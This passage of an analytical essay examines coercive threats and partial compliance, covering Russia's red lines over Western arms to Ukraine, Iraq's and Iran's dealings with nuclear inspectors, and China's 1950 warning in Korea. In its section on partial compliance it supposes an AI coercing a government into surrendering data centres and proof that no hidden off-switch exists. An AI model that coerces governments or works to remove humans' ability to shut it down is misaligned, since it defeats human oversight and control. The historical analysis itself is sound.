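| June 2022 | The United States delivers HIMARS rocket artillery, with a range of 77 km | Putin threatens to strike targets in the West, according to The Moscow Times | Protests, but no attack on a NATO country |
| January 2023 | Britain, Germany and the United States promise modern tanks | Pro-Kremlin media treat Western tanks as a red line | The same media ridicule the tanks, and official nuclear rhetoric goes quiet |
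| May 2023 | Britain sends Storm Shadow missiles, with a range of up to 250 km | Russian leaders have said that an attack on Crimea would "ignite judgment day" | The Russian ambassador in London calls the decision a "big escalation" |
| May 2023 | The United States approves F-16 training for Ukrainian pilots | Putin has said that the jets would draw the United States into direct conflict | No attack outside Ukraine |
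| October 2023 | Ukraine receives and fires its first ATACMS, an American ballistic missile | In September 2022 Russia said longer-range weapons would make the United States a "party to the conflict" | Putin calls the delivery "another mistake" |
| May 2024 | The United States lets Ukraine fire some American weapons, but not ATACMS, into Russia near Kharkiv | The Kremlin has called such strikes a red line | Nuclear hints, and a threat to arm other countries against Ukraine's allies |
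| August 2024 | Ukrainian troops enter Russia's Kursk region | None about this move, which Ukraine did not announce | A counter-offensive, and in September a broader nuclear doctrine |
| November 2024 | The United States lets Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia | Putin says this would mean that NATO countries "are at war with Russia" | Russia fires a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro |

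Until mid-2024, Russia answered Western arms deliveries to Ukraine almost entirely with words. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Russia made 24 prominent statements about red lines in 2022 and 15 in 2023. Russia did move some tactical nuclear weapons, which are built for battlefield use, to neighbouring Belarus, but kept them under its own control.

Russian leaders rarely specified which red lines they meant. PONARS Eurasia's *All Blushes of Autumn* describes an interview in which a journalist listed tanks, aircraft and depleted uranium shells, and told Putin that many people thought the West had crossed not only red lines but purple ones. Putin answered, "Yes, they do," which left open whether he agreed.

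### Learning by doing

Stein calls the American method "learning by doing". President Joe Biden began by setting limits in public. He said the United States did not want a war between NATO and Russia, would not fight unless Russia attacked it or its allies, would not try to remove Putin, and was not "encouraging or enabling Ukraine to strike beyond its borders". He also warned Russia that any use of nuclear weapons would bring "severe consequences".

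Officials then approved a somewhat more capable weapon and waited. If Russia only protested, they considered Ukraine's next request. Within a year, the United States and its allies had sent or promised weapons they had initially ruled out. Biden still refused to enforce a no-fly zone, because NATO and Russian pilots might have shot at each other.

Restrictions kept the steps small. The United States barred Ukraine from firing HIMARS into Russia and, according to reports mentioned in CISAC's *Arming Ukraine without crossing Russia’s red lines*, had modified the rockets to make this impossible. Some ATACMS can fly 300 km, but the first ones Ukraine received could reach only about 160 km, less than the British missiles it had already been firing for five months.

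Western governments also announced many of the weapons in advance. More than three weeks before the first HIMARS arrived, Biden explained what he would and would not send. The notice gave Russia time to object before Ukraine used the weapons, and made it less likely that its leaders would mistake a delivery for the start of something larger, as some Soviet officials did when Clay's soldiers practised knocking down a wall. But the United States gave its May 2024 permission quietly.

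*Threading the Needle*, an article on the use of conventional force in crises between nuclear powers, explains why such limits might work. It lists limits on the location of the fighting, the targets, the number and types of forces, and the duration of the operation. These limits reduce the risk of accidents and suggest to the other side that the attacker's aims are modest. Western governments mostly respected the first three limits but could not control the duration of the war, which has lasted almost five years. The article also says that the attacker needs nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Ukraine has none, though the United States does. The theory concerns states that use their own armies, so it applies to arms deliveries only by analogy.

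By mid-2023, American officials were telling reporters that a key reason they dismissed Putin's threats was that he had not followed through on earlier ones. Stein thinks it was sensible to send arms in small steps with pauses between them, but warns that leaders can "overlearn" from steps that went well, because the coercer's threshold moves as the war changes. She quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, who warned that with small steps "most likely you will not know that you have crossed the red line."

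### The autumn of 2022

American officials worried most about Russian nuclear use in autumn 2022, after Ukrainian advances rather than an arms delivery. In September, Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv in the north-east and were pushing Russian forces back around Kherson in the south. Putin mobilised 300,000 men. American intelligence then overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, though Putin reportedly took no part. Reports of the conversation circulated in the American government in mid-October, at almost the same time as Russia's defence minister accused Ukraine of planning to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material.

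American officials took Russia's nuclear threats seriously without assuming that Russia would carry them out. William Burns, the director of the CIA, called nuclear use "a risk that we cannot afford to take lightly", but added that the threats were meant to intimidate. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said he thought about managing escalation every day because Russia had "the capability to destroy humanity".

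The American government responded with talks and warnings rather than another probe. Milley telephoned his Russian counterpart, General Valery Gerasimov, and they discussed the conditions under which Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use. Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service and warned him of the consequences of nuclear use. American officials also informally signaled that they planned to answer a tactical nuclear strike with conventional weapons. International inspectors went to Ukraine and found no dirty bomb, which helped because some Russian generals may have believed the accusation. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, persuaded China's leader to join him in opposing any use of nuclear weapons in the war.

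On 27 October, Putin said that Russia saw "no need" to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Horovitz and Stolze write that nuclear threats were a daily event that October and describe their "sudden demise" in November. Nobody outside the Kremlin can tell which of the American, German and Chinese efforts mattered, or whether Putin had considered a strike. But the scare suggests that the danger depended more on how badly Russia was losing than on which weapons had arrived. If so, a missile's range is a poor measure of how large a step it is to supply it, because a short-range weapon that helps defeat an army may be more provocative than a long-range one that changes little.

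### American missiles in Russia

For months in 2024, the United States refused to let Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles into Russia. Russia Matters' *Does Western Help With Missile Targeting Cross Putin's Red Line* describes an unusually specific warning that Putin gave on 12 September. He argued that allowing such strikes would put NATO countries at war with Russia, partly because Ukraine needed their help to carry them out.

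Biden changed his mind in November, after American, South Korean and NATO officials reported that North Korean troops were in Russia, apparently to help drive the Ukrainians out of Kursk (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). So his decision was a response to a step Russia had just taken as well as the next in a series of probes. Ukraine then fired at least 31 ATACMS and 14 British Storm Shadows in about half a dozen strikes, according to Russian figures in New Kontinent that neither Ukraine nor the United States disputed.

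Russia did not attack a NATO country, but on 21 November it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at an industrial complex in Dnipro. Putin said this was his answer to the American and British missiles, according to ABC News' *The week that upped the stakes of the Ukraine war*. In *Escalation Management*, Baev (2024) thinks that the missile's multiple warheads make it better suited to nuclear strikes than conventional ones, and that the attack had far more strategic resonance than material effect.

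The Oreshnik launch is hard to classify as either a bluff or an executed threat. It fell far short of the war with NATO that Putin had described, but it went beyond verbal threats by showing that a missile designed for nuclear warheads could reach its target. Russia might have fired it as a last warning before going further, or because it was unwilling to go further but needed to respond in some way.

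The United States later tightened its rules again. In August 2025, Shafaq News' *US bars Kyiv from using long range missiles in Russia* (2025) relayed a report that the Pentagon had rejected at least one Ukrainian request to fire ATACMS into Russia.

### Ukraine's own missiles in 2026

Ukraine increasingly relied on drones and missiles it made itself. Western governments could discourage their use but could not simply withhold them. In August 2026, Putin threatened a "more destructive" response to Ukrainian strikes on Russian logistics, according to the Ukrainian news report *Кремль погрожує “відповідними діями” за далекобійні удари України* (Алексєєв, 2026). On 1 October, he said that a direct attack on Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, or on "maybe some other territories" would raise the question of using all Russia's weapons (ABC News, *Putin warns of using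 'all weapons' in its arsenal*, 2026). The same day, he repeated that Western help with deep strikes amounted to direct involvement in the war (Hindustan Times, *Russia-Ukraine tensions rising?*).

Ukraine then hit one of the most prominent targets available, the bridge linking Russia to occupied Crimea. On 17 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian missiles had brought down one of its arches, according to Meduza's *Zelensky calls Crimea bridge strike an ‘unprecedented operation’* (2026). Putin promised a "painful" response. Early on 20 November, Russia launched more than 80 missiles and 400 drones, killing at least eight people, damaging the power grid and hitting three bridges in Kyiv. The Straits Times' *Russia pounds Ukraine, killing 8, as missile lands in Poland* adds that two Russian missiles probably came down in Poland, where European troops were holding exercises.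 The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called this deliberate, which would mean that Russia was also testing NATO.

Russia had therefore carried out the conventional threat it made in August, though it had been bombing Ukrainian cities and power stations for years and might have launched a similar attack anyway. It did not carry out a nuclear threat. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on 23 November Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. But he conceded that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for one. *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an American think tank's analysis, interprets Medvedev's article as an attempt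 to make Western governments restrain Ukraine.

*The Kremlin has once again started talking about nuclear weapons* (UNN, 2026) reported that two days later Jared Kushner, an American envoy, said Putin had assured American negotiators that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. If Kushner's account is accurate, Putin was much milder in private than his officials were in public. His assurance is useful evidence of how seriously to take the public threats, though he could change his mind and had an interest in seeming reasonable during talks.

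### Was the caution necessary?

Critics of the Western approach think that it gave Russia time and gained nothing. Solodkyy (2024), in *The Failure of ‘Escalation Management’*, argues from Kyiv that Western fear of Russia deepened and prolonged the war. The critics' case rests on four premises:

1. Russia threatened serious consequences if the West took these steps.
2. The West took them, and the consequences did not follow.
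3. Russia was therefore bluffing, and would also have tolerated the same weapons if they had arrived sooner and all together.
4. The delay cost Ukraine lives and territory.

Russia made many threats, but few were specific enough for anyone to tell whether it had carried them out. Putin's warning on the day of the invasion didn't mention rocket artillery or describe a penalty, so nobody can show that Russia failed to impose one. His warning of September 2024 is better evidence for the critics, because he named the act and its consequence in advance.

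Russia has not used a nuclear weapon or openly attacked a NATO country, but it may have retaliated in ways it could deny. According to Vesti.bg's *Путин предупреди Запада* (2026), NATO and several European governments accuse Russia of cyberattacks, sabotage and espionage meant to weaken their support for Ukraine. Russia calls the sabotage allegations absurd. Even if they are true, a hostile Russia might have done these things whatever the West sent to Ukraine, so the acts count as punishment only if Western deliveries made them more frequent or severe.

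The main disagreement is over whether Russia was bluffing. Defenders of the policy argue that Russia tolerated the steps because they were small, so its restraint reveals little about how it would have treated a large one. CIDP, a Canadian policy brief, similarly argues that Russian brinkmanship mostly failed because the allies responded firmly while trying to reduce tensions.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially sees a 40% chance that Russia is resolute, and that a bluffing Russia would never use nuclear weapons. If a resolute Russia had an independent 30% chance of using them at each of the eight steps, its restraint throughout would lower the observer's estimate to 4%. If the chance was only 2% at each step, the estimate would fall only to 36%. The critics and the defenders can therefore agree about what happened and still disagree about whether Russia was bluffing.

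The Kursk incursion is the critics' best evidence, since it was large and unannounced. Within two weeks, Ukraine held 1,250 square kilometres of undisputed Russian territory and had used American HIMARS to destroy a Russian convoy there. Russia responded with conventional forces. But the incursion came after more than two years of gradual steps, and while Russia was advancing elsewhere in Ukraine. It shows that Russia could tolerate a large shock in August 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about the autumn of 2022, when Russia's army was retreating and a sudden delivery of tanks, jets and missiles might have looked like the beginning of a rout.

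The delay in arming Ukraine probably did real harm, but caution explains only part of the delay. Stein points out that shortages and training would have slowed deliveries anyway, and six months of party conflict in Congress held up the American aid package of April 2024. Caution more clearly explains the refusal to allow long-range strikes, because Ukraine already had the missiles. In August 2024, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, identified 225 military sites in Russia within ATACMS range. Biden permitted the strikes almost three months later. George Barros, an analyst at the institute, told The Washington Times (2024) that the United States seemed to send enough to prevent a catastrophe but not enough for Ukraine to succeed.

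*Threading the Needle* describes the same trade-off more generally, in that a state that limits its use of force to avoid escalation also makes it harder to win. In AOL's *All the times Putin has threatened war with Nato*, the intelligence analyst Justin Crump argues that the Kremlin used its red lines partly to slow Western support. Stein agrees that the threats limited the pace and scope of deliveries but didn't stop them. Russia may have gained a good deal from threats it never meant to carry out, because when a target is slow to test a bluff, the bluffer gets much of what it wants in the meantime.

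On balance, the critics have a strong case about the later delays and a weaker one about 2022. By mid-2024, Western governments had seen Russia tolerate long-range strikes on Crimea, which it claims as its own territory, and they had less reason to fear that the Russian army would collapse. In the first year they had not yet seen that tolerance, they had more reason to fear a collapse, and misjudging Russia's response could have led to nuclear war.

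### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Russian records from the autumn of 2022 would be the most useful evidence. The defenders would have a much stronger case if the records showed that Putin had ordered preparations for a nuclear strike and cancelled them because of what Milley and Burns said. Evidence that he had ruled out nuclear use from the start and ordered his officials to threaten it anyway would greatly strengthen the critics' case. Stein reports no sign up to mid-2023 that Russia had put strategic weapons on high alert. This slightly favours the critics, though a government can seriously discuss a strike long before it moves any warheads.

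Even a Russian government that was ready to use nuclear weapons might not have cared whether tanks arrived in January or June. To show that the gradual pace of deliveries mattered, the records would have to contain Russian plans that called for a different response to a sudden increase in Western support than to a slow one.

Researchers could test the claim about sabotage without Russian records by comparing the dates of attacks in Europe with the dates of Western decisions. If Russia was punishing particular steps, attacks should increase after each one, especially in the countries that took it. If Russia's hostility towards the West was mainly a response to American missiles hitting its territory, it should have eased when those strikes became rarer under the American restrictions of 2025.

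None of this would reveal where Russia's threshold is now. In Stein's view, Russia raised its threshold for nuclear use before the war because it had grown more confident in its conventional forces, and their poor performance in the war could lower it again. Responsible Statecraft's *Russian hawks push Putin to escalate as US crosses more ‘red lines’* describes how Russian hawks responded to the unpunished steps by pressing Putin to escalate, because he had failed to back up his threats.

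## Partial compliance in Iraq and Iran

Russia wanted Western governments to refrain from arming Ukraine, whereas the coercers of Iraq and Iran demanded that each country give up weapons or nuclear work and let inspectors verify that it had. For years at a time, both governments did only part of this.

### Why a target complies in part

A government might meet only part of a demand, for example by delivering seven of its ten data centres when an AI has demanded them all. It may want to buy time, find the least the coercer will accept, save face, or hide what it is keeping.

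If the government is buying time, it needs the AI to stay patient until something changes, such as the evacuation of a threatened city. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, list buying time as an option for a state at a disadvantage, or one that hopes to protect its most important interests by negotiating first. If the government is trying to find the least the AI will accept, it stops at seven to see whether the AI objects, much as Dulles offered to accept East German guards partly to learn what the Soviets wanted. A government that wants to save face plans to deliver all ten, but late or under another name, so that it doesn't seem to be obeying. A government with something to hide might say that the other three buildings burned down, and keep their machines in a warehouse.

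The AI receives seven data centres in every case, so it may learn more from what makes the government deliver the eighth. A government looking for the least it can hand over should give way under pressure, and one trying to save face should give way when it has an excuse. One that is hiding something will probably give way only when the AI shows that it knows about the warehouse. A government that is buying time will ask for another extension. Governments can have several of these purposes at once, and officials in the same government may disagree about which one they are pursuing.

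A demand with separable parts encourages this behaviour because each delivery reduces what the coercer can still gain by punishing. Once the AI has nine of the ten data centres, it has little reason to use its weapons over the last one. Punishment might also end the deliveries. But if the AI settles for nine, the government learns that it didn't have to deliver the tenth, and will hold something back next time. A target can exploit the coercer's shrinking incentive to punish by leaving whatever it values most until last.

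A coercer that can divide the reward doesn't have to choose between punishing partial compliance and settling for it. In 1994 France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions on Iraq gradually as it complied. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

### Inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, sent inspectors. Sanctions would continue until Iraq had disarmed, and a breach could restart the war.

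Saddam Hussein secretly ordered his officials to destroy most of the undeclared weapons that year, along with records that could have proved the destruction. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of his meetings, shows that he expected the inspections to be short. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programmes, advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's closest advisers, feared that admitting more would give the United States a pretext to attack.

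In September 1991, inspectors in Baghdad found documents describing Iraq's work on nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials seized some of the papers and refused to let the team leave with the rest. The inspectors stayed in the car park for four days, until the Security Council threatened to act and Iraq let them go with the documents. Iraq guarded information more closely than buildings. When inspectors asked Saddam to either explain the purpose of eight buildings at Al-Atheer or lose them, he let the buildings be destroyed.

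American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat". Threats and information both helped to produce the retreats. On 7 August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began telling inspectors what he knew. Within a week, an Iraqi official had listed the programmes Kamil could reveal, and Iraq then admitted all of them. Officials packed documents, microfiches and videotapes into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face.

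At the time, it had the opposite effect. The inspectors learned that Iraq had put biological agents into missile warheads, which they had not suspected, and took this as evidence of how well Iraq could lie. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) writes in *Cheater's Dilemma* that new revelations made an end to the sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. According to the Belfer Center's notice of a seminar she gave, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, they kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

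The cycle ended in 1998. In February the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, obtained a promise of unrestricted access. Phillips and Holmes (1998), in *The Anatomy of Clinton's Failure in Iraq*, objected that Saddam had repeatedly broken such promises without being punished. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, calculated that Annan's deal had produced four months of inspections and a later compromise only a few weeks. On 5 August Iraq stopped cooperating. In November, after the United States and Britain threatened to attack, it agreed to resume, then changed its mind again. The inspectors left on 16 December, and the United States and Britain struck Iraq with aircraft and missiles over four days in Operation Desert Fox.

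Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had carried out 95% of the UN resolutions in three years, and that the remaining 5% might take another ten. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said. He described the choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and Aziz later described it the same way to a writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Saddam refused even though he expected air strikes in response. He did not expect an invasion.

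Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this problem the assurance dilemma, in which even a severe and believable threat can fail because the target doesn't believe that complying will spare it. Saddam had good reason for doubt, since US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had rejected the view in 1997 that sanctions should end once Iraq disarmed. By 1998, Saddam had concluded that no amount of compliance would satisfy the United States, so he was no longer testing how much was enough.

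### Schram on why Iraq kept the inspectors out

Iraq did not let the inspectors back for almost four years. In the working paper *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) argues that Desert Fox contributed to this by showing Saddam that the United States could punish him without a war. Schram calls such limited attacks "hassling". In his model, the target decides how far to defy the coercer, which then accepts the defiance, hassles the target or goes to war. The target doesn't know exactly how able or willing the coercer is to hassle. A coercer that is good at hassling needs war less, so it tolerates more defiance before it invades.

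In one of Schram's numerical examples, there is a 20% chance that the coercer is the type less suited to hassling. At first, the target can raise its defiance to 0.625 on the model's scale without provoking war with either type. It could go to 0.675 by risking war with the less suited type, but the extra 0.05 isn't worth the risk. Then both types get better at hassling, and the better-suited type improves much more. The safe level rises only to 0.65, while the risky level rises to 0.825. The target now takes the risk, and the chance of war rises from zero to 20%.

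Schram suggests that Saddam made a similar gamble. Refusing inspectors kept the details of Iraq's defences from its enemies. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction, and that Iraq could have absorbed another strike like the one in 1998. In a recorded conversation, an adviser had predicted that the Americans would use air strikes instead of troops. But foreign governments couldn't see that Iraq was hiding weakness, so when it turned inspectors away, it appeared to them to be building weapons and therefore growing more dangerous.

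Saddam's remark to the FBI is weak evidence of what he had thought years earlier, since he was a prisoner with reasons to present himself well. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for the claim that he was bluffing Iran, and argues that Iraqi officials feared punishment by the United States if they admitted past violations. But Schram's explanation of the gamble doesn't depend entirely on Iran. Saddam could have wanted the inspectors out for several reasons and still have judged, from experience, that the consequence would be a few nights of bombing.

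Schram's account also fits the period from 1998 to 2002 better than the last months before the war. In November 2002, as the United States prepared to invade, Saddam readmitted the inspectors. This supports Schram's view that the prospect of war influenced Saddam more than the prospect of air strikes did. *Sanctions with Inspectors* concedes that its theory does not explain this decision.

### How incomplete answers became evidence in 2003

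When the inspectors returned, Iraq had no banned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to surrender. The inspectors turned to missiles that exceeded the permitted range by thirty kilometres. Hans Blix, who led the new UN inspection body, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi search for evidence and witnesses. But Iraq could not document what it had secretly destroyed in 1991, and the gaps in its account looked like proof that it was still hiding weapons.

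President George W. Bush later wondered why Saddam would risk a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no weapons of mass destruction. This reasoning assumes that a disarmed Iraq would have been open. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that Iraq is armed, and that an armed Iraq would give incomplete answers nine times in ten. If a disarmed Iraq would do so only one time in ten, incomplete answers raise the chance that Iraq is armed to 90%. If a disarmed Iraq would do so seven times in ten, because it had burned its records and feared the consequences of confessing, the same answers raise the chance only to 56%.

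Here American officials misread a target, whereas in the earlier examples targets misread a coercer. A target that partly complies to learn about the coercer also gives the coercer information about itself, which the coercer may misread.

It is less clear that better compliance would have prevented the invasion. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into a security school, which attributes the war mainly to fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorist links, and a hegemony school, which attributes it mainly to a desire to extend American dominance. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva takes the security view, arguing that the United States invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme. But Bush said in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam must go, and in March 2003 he privately held that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam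 left. Iraq's record of concealment made the case for war easier to believe, whether or not it motivated the invasion.

### Iran's announced breaches

Iran obtained better terms through partial compliance before it began to breach the 2015 nuclear agreement. From 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium (raising the share of the type of atom that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). Iran refused to stop completely. In November 2013 it froze its most sensitive work in exchange for limited sanctions relief, and the 2015 agreement let it enrich to 3.67%, enough for a power station but far below the 90% needed for a bomb.

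In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing the agreement's limits in stages, about sixty days apart, unless the remaining parties, chiefly Britain, France and Germany, made up for its lost trade. It said it would reverse the steps if they did.

| Date | Limit in the 2015 agreement | What Iran did |
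|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | A stockpile of 202.8 kg of enriched uranium | Let the stockpile grow to about 205 kg |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Restrictions on testing advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Dropped the restrictions |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground site at Fordow | Resumed enrichment there |
| January 2020 | A cap on the number of centrifuges | Announced that it no longer accepted the cap |
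| January 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to 20% |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to 60% |

Iran's first breach of the nuclear agreement exceeded the limit by about 1%. Iran announced its violations and let IAEA inspectors measure them, whereas Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret and so was not believed when it said they were gone. Iran's advance notice and the sixty days between steps gave the Europeans time to offer something before the next breach. They started the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not restore UN sanctions. Iran could reasonably conclude that these early breaches were not serious enough to make them do so.

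The later steps were harder to reverse. Iran could dilute its uranium or send it abroad, but its engineers would retain what they had learned about advanced centrifuges. In February 2021 it also cut back inspections, and under a temporary arrangement it kept some IAEA cameras running but withheld the recordings. By June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, about sixteen times the permitted enrichment level, and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. The total was more than forty times the permitted stockpile.

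### The deadline and the attacks of June 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and reportedly allowing two months for a new agreement. Talks began on 12 April, but it was unclear whether the two months ran from the letter or from the first meeting. The demand was also unclear. In mid-April the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could continue enriching uranium to 3.67%, then said the next day that it had to stop enrichment altogether. Iran would have found it hard to work out the least that the United States would accept.

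Iran kept enriching uranium while it negotiated, and its stock enriched to 60% grew from about 275 kg in February to 441 kg in June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. According to a later IAEA report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, this finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Also on 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of 13 June, before the visit. The attack came two days before the next round of talks and, as Trump pointed out, on day 61 of his ultimatum. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

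Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, so neither the deadline nor the IAEA finding can have been the original cause, and the timing does not show that Iran was punished for delay. Iran's growing stockpile is a more plausible cause. Iran also faced two coercers, so Israel might have attacked even if Iran had found the minimum that Washington would accept.

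Iran's cooperation has since followed a cycle much like Iraq's. On 2 July 2025 its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September Iran agreed in Cairo to new inspection procedures, but later that month the Europeans brought back UN sanctions. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

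The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed Khamenei. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes a ceasefire in April, a memorandum in June that soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and an American blockade of Iranian ports. According to Sky News Arabia, Trump said in late November that the United States would strike a site known as Pickaxe Mountain if it acted again, although it had seen no real activity there.

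In September 2026 Iran let inspectors visit its nuclear power station at Bushehr but none of the bombed sites. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5%, so it is among the least sensitive places Iran could have opened. The visit could serve any of the four purposes. Iran may be waiting for American pressure to ease, or finding out how little access will satisfy the IAEA. It may not want to look as if bombing forced it to open the other sites, or it may be hiding what remains of its uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA has asked for "incremental steps", which gives Iran a respectable reason to offer a little at a time. The IAEA cannot say where Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is. As Iraq showed, that does not prove Iran is building a bomb, but it is still a concern.

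### What Iran's leaders are known to have thought

There is no public archive of Iranian leaders' private discussions comparable to Saddam's recordings, so outsiders rely mostly on official statements. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. These statements show Iran's bargaining position, but outsiders can't tell from them whether its leaders would open the sites if the threats stopped.

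Commentary in Manara Magazine (2026) infers that after 2018 Tehran saw little reason to comply again in 2019, because complying in 2015 had not protected Iran from renewed pressure. This is a sensible inference, and the reasoning closely resembles what Saddam said in private. But it is based on Iran's actions, and American officials confidently drew the same kind of inference from Iraq's actions in 2003 and were wrong.

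### When partial compliance paid

Partial compliance brought a better settlement when the coercers had agreed to exchange specific steps for specific relief, as with Iran's freeze in 2013 and Libya's decision in April 1999 to hand over two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. The UN suspended its sanctions on Libya even though Libya kept a secret nuclear programme, because the United States and Britain had offered to tie the UN sanctions to the bombing case and keep separate American sanctions for the weapons.

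Iraq's compromises in 1998 mostly gained it time, and each gained less than the one before. Iran's breaches were followed by almost six years without an open attack on its nuclear sites, though it suffered sabotage and severe sanctions. Iran used that time to build up a stockpile. The stockpile was meant as leverage if Iran's public offers to reverse the breaches were sincere, but it also gave Iran's enemies a stronger reason to attack.

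Partial compliance was most harmful to Iraq, whose coercers could not verify what it had already given up. If a government gave up seven of ten data centres, an AI coercing it could more easily believe this because it could count them. But if the AI also demanded proof that the government had no hidden way to switch it off, the government would be closer to Iraq's position. Even if it surrendered every switch it had, the AI might take each one as evidence that there were more.

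## How testing a threat backfires

Iraq suffered because American officials misread its incomplete answers. A government that tests a threat runs a similar risk of being misread. It may also misjudge the coercer, provoke it by mistake, teach it something useful, or set off a threat that takes effect without anyone deciding to carry it out.

### A mild reaction taken for weakness

A coercer may need time to carry out a threat it means. If the target sees little happen in the meantime and decides the coercer was bluffing, it may then defy the threat on a much larger scale. The United States made this mistake in Korea in the autumn of 1950, although it was trying to win a war rather than test a threat.

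North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. By late September, a largely American force under the UN flag had pushed the invaders back to the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two countries, and the United States had to decide whether to cross it. On 29 September, Kirk (1950), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that China was probably hoping to bluff the UN out of crossing, but he advised prudence.

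On 3 October, the Chinese premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950) reports that Zhou told Panikkar China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The summary accompanying the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), taken from Chinese papers, is less explicit, stating that China would "take charge of the issue". Thompson's *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)* records that the State Department passed the warning to the Army the same day.

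American forces crossed anyway. Around 11 October, the Chinese foreign ministry said the Chinese people could not "stand idly by". A day later, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, the CIA told the White House in a secret report that there was "no convincing indication" that China would intervene. On 13 October, Mao Zedong and his colleagues agreed to send troops. In *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950), Mao proposed attacking South Korean units first because his army was confident it could deal with them. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a copy of a US Army history, estimates that about 80,000 Chinese soldiers had entered Korea by 1 November.

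Chinese forces attacked on 25 October, hit several South Korean regiments and one American regiment hard, and stopped on 6 November. A CIA account (1988) describes the offensive as ending "as mysteriously as it had begun". General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, resumed his advance towards the Chinese border just after Thanksgiving. In late November, thirty Chinese divisions attacked his forces, when American charts showed only twelve.

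American officials received repeated warnings and weighed the chance of Chinese intervention throughout the advance (Ovodenko, 2007), yet the attack still surprised both military and civilian leaders (Rose, 2001, *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*). MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, dismissed captured Chinese soldiers as a few experts or advisers (Brookings, *Catastrophe on the Yalu*). According to History Is Now Magazine, a popular history site, the UN command thought China would have intervened earlier if it had wanted to, and had missed its chance.

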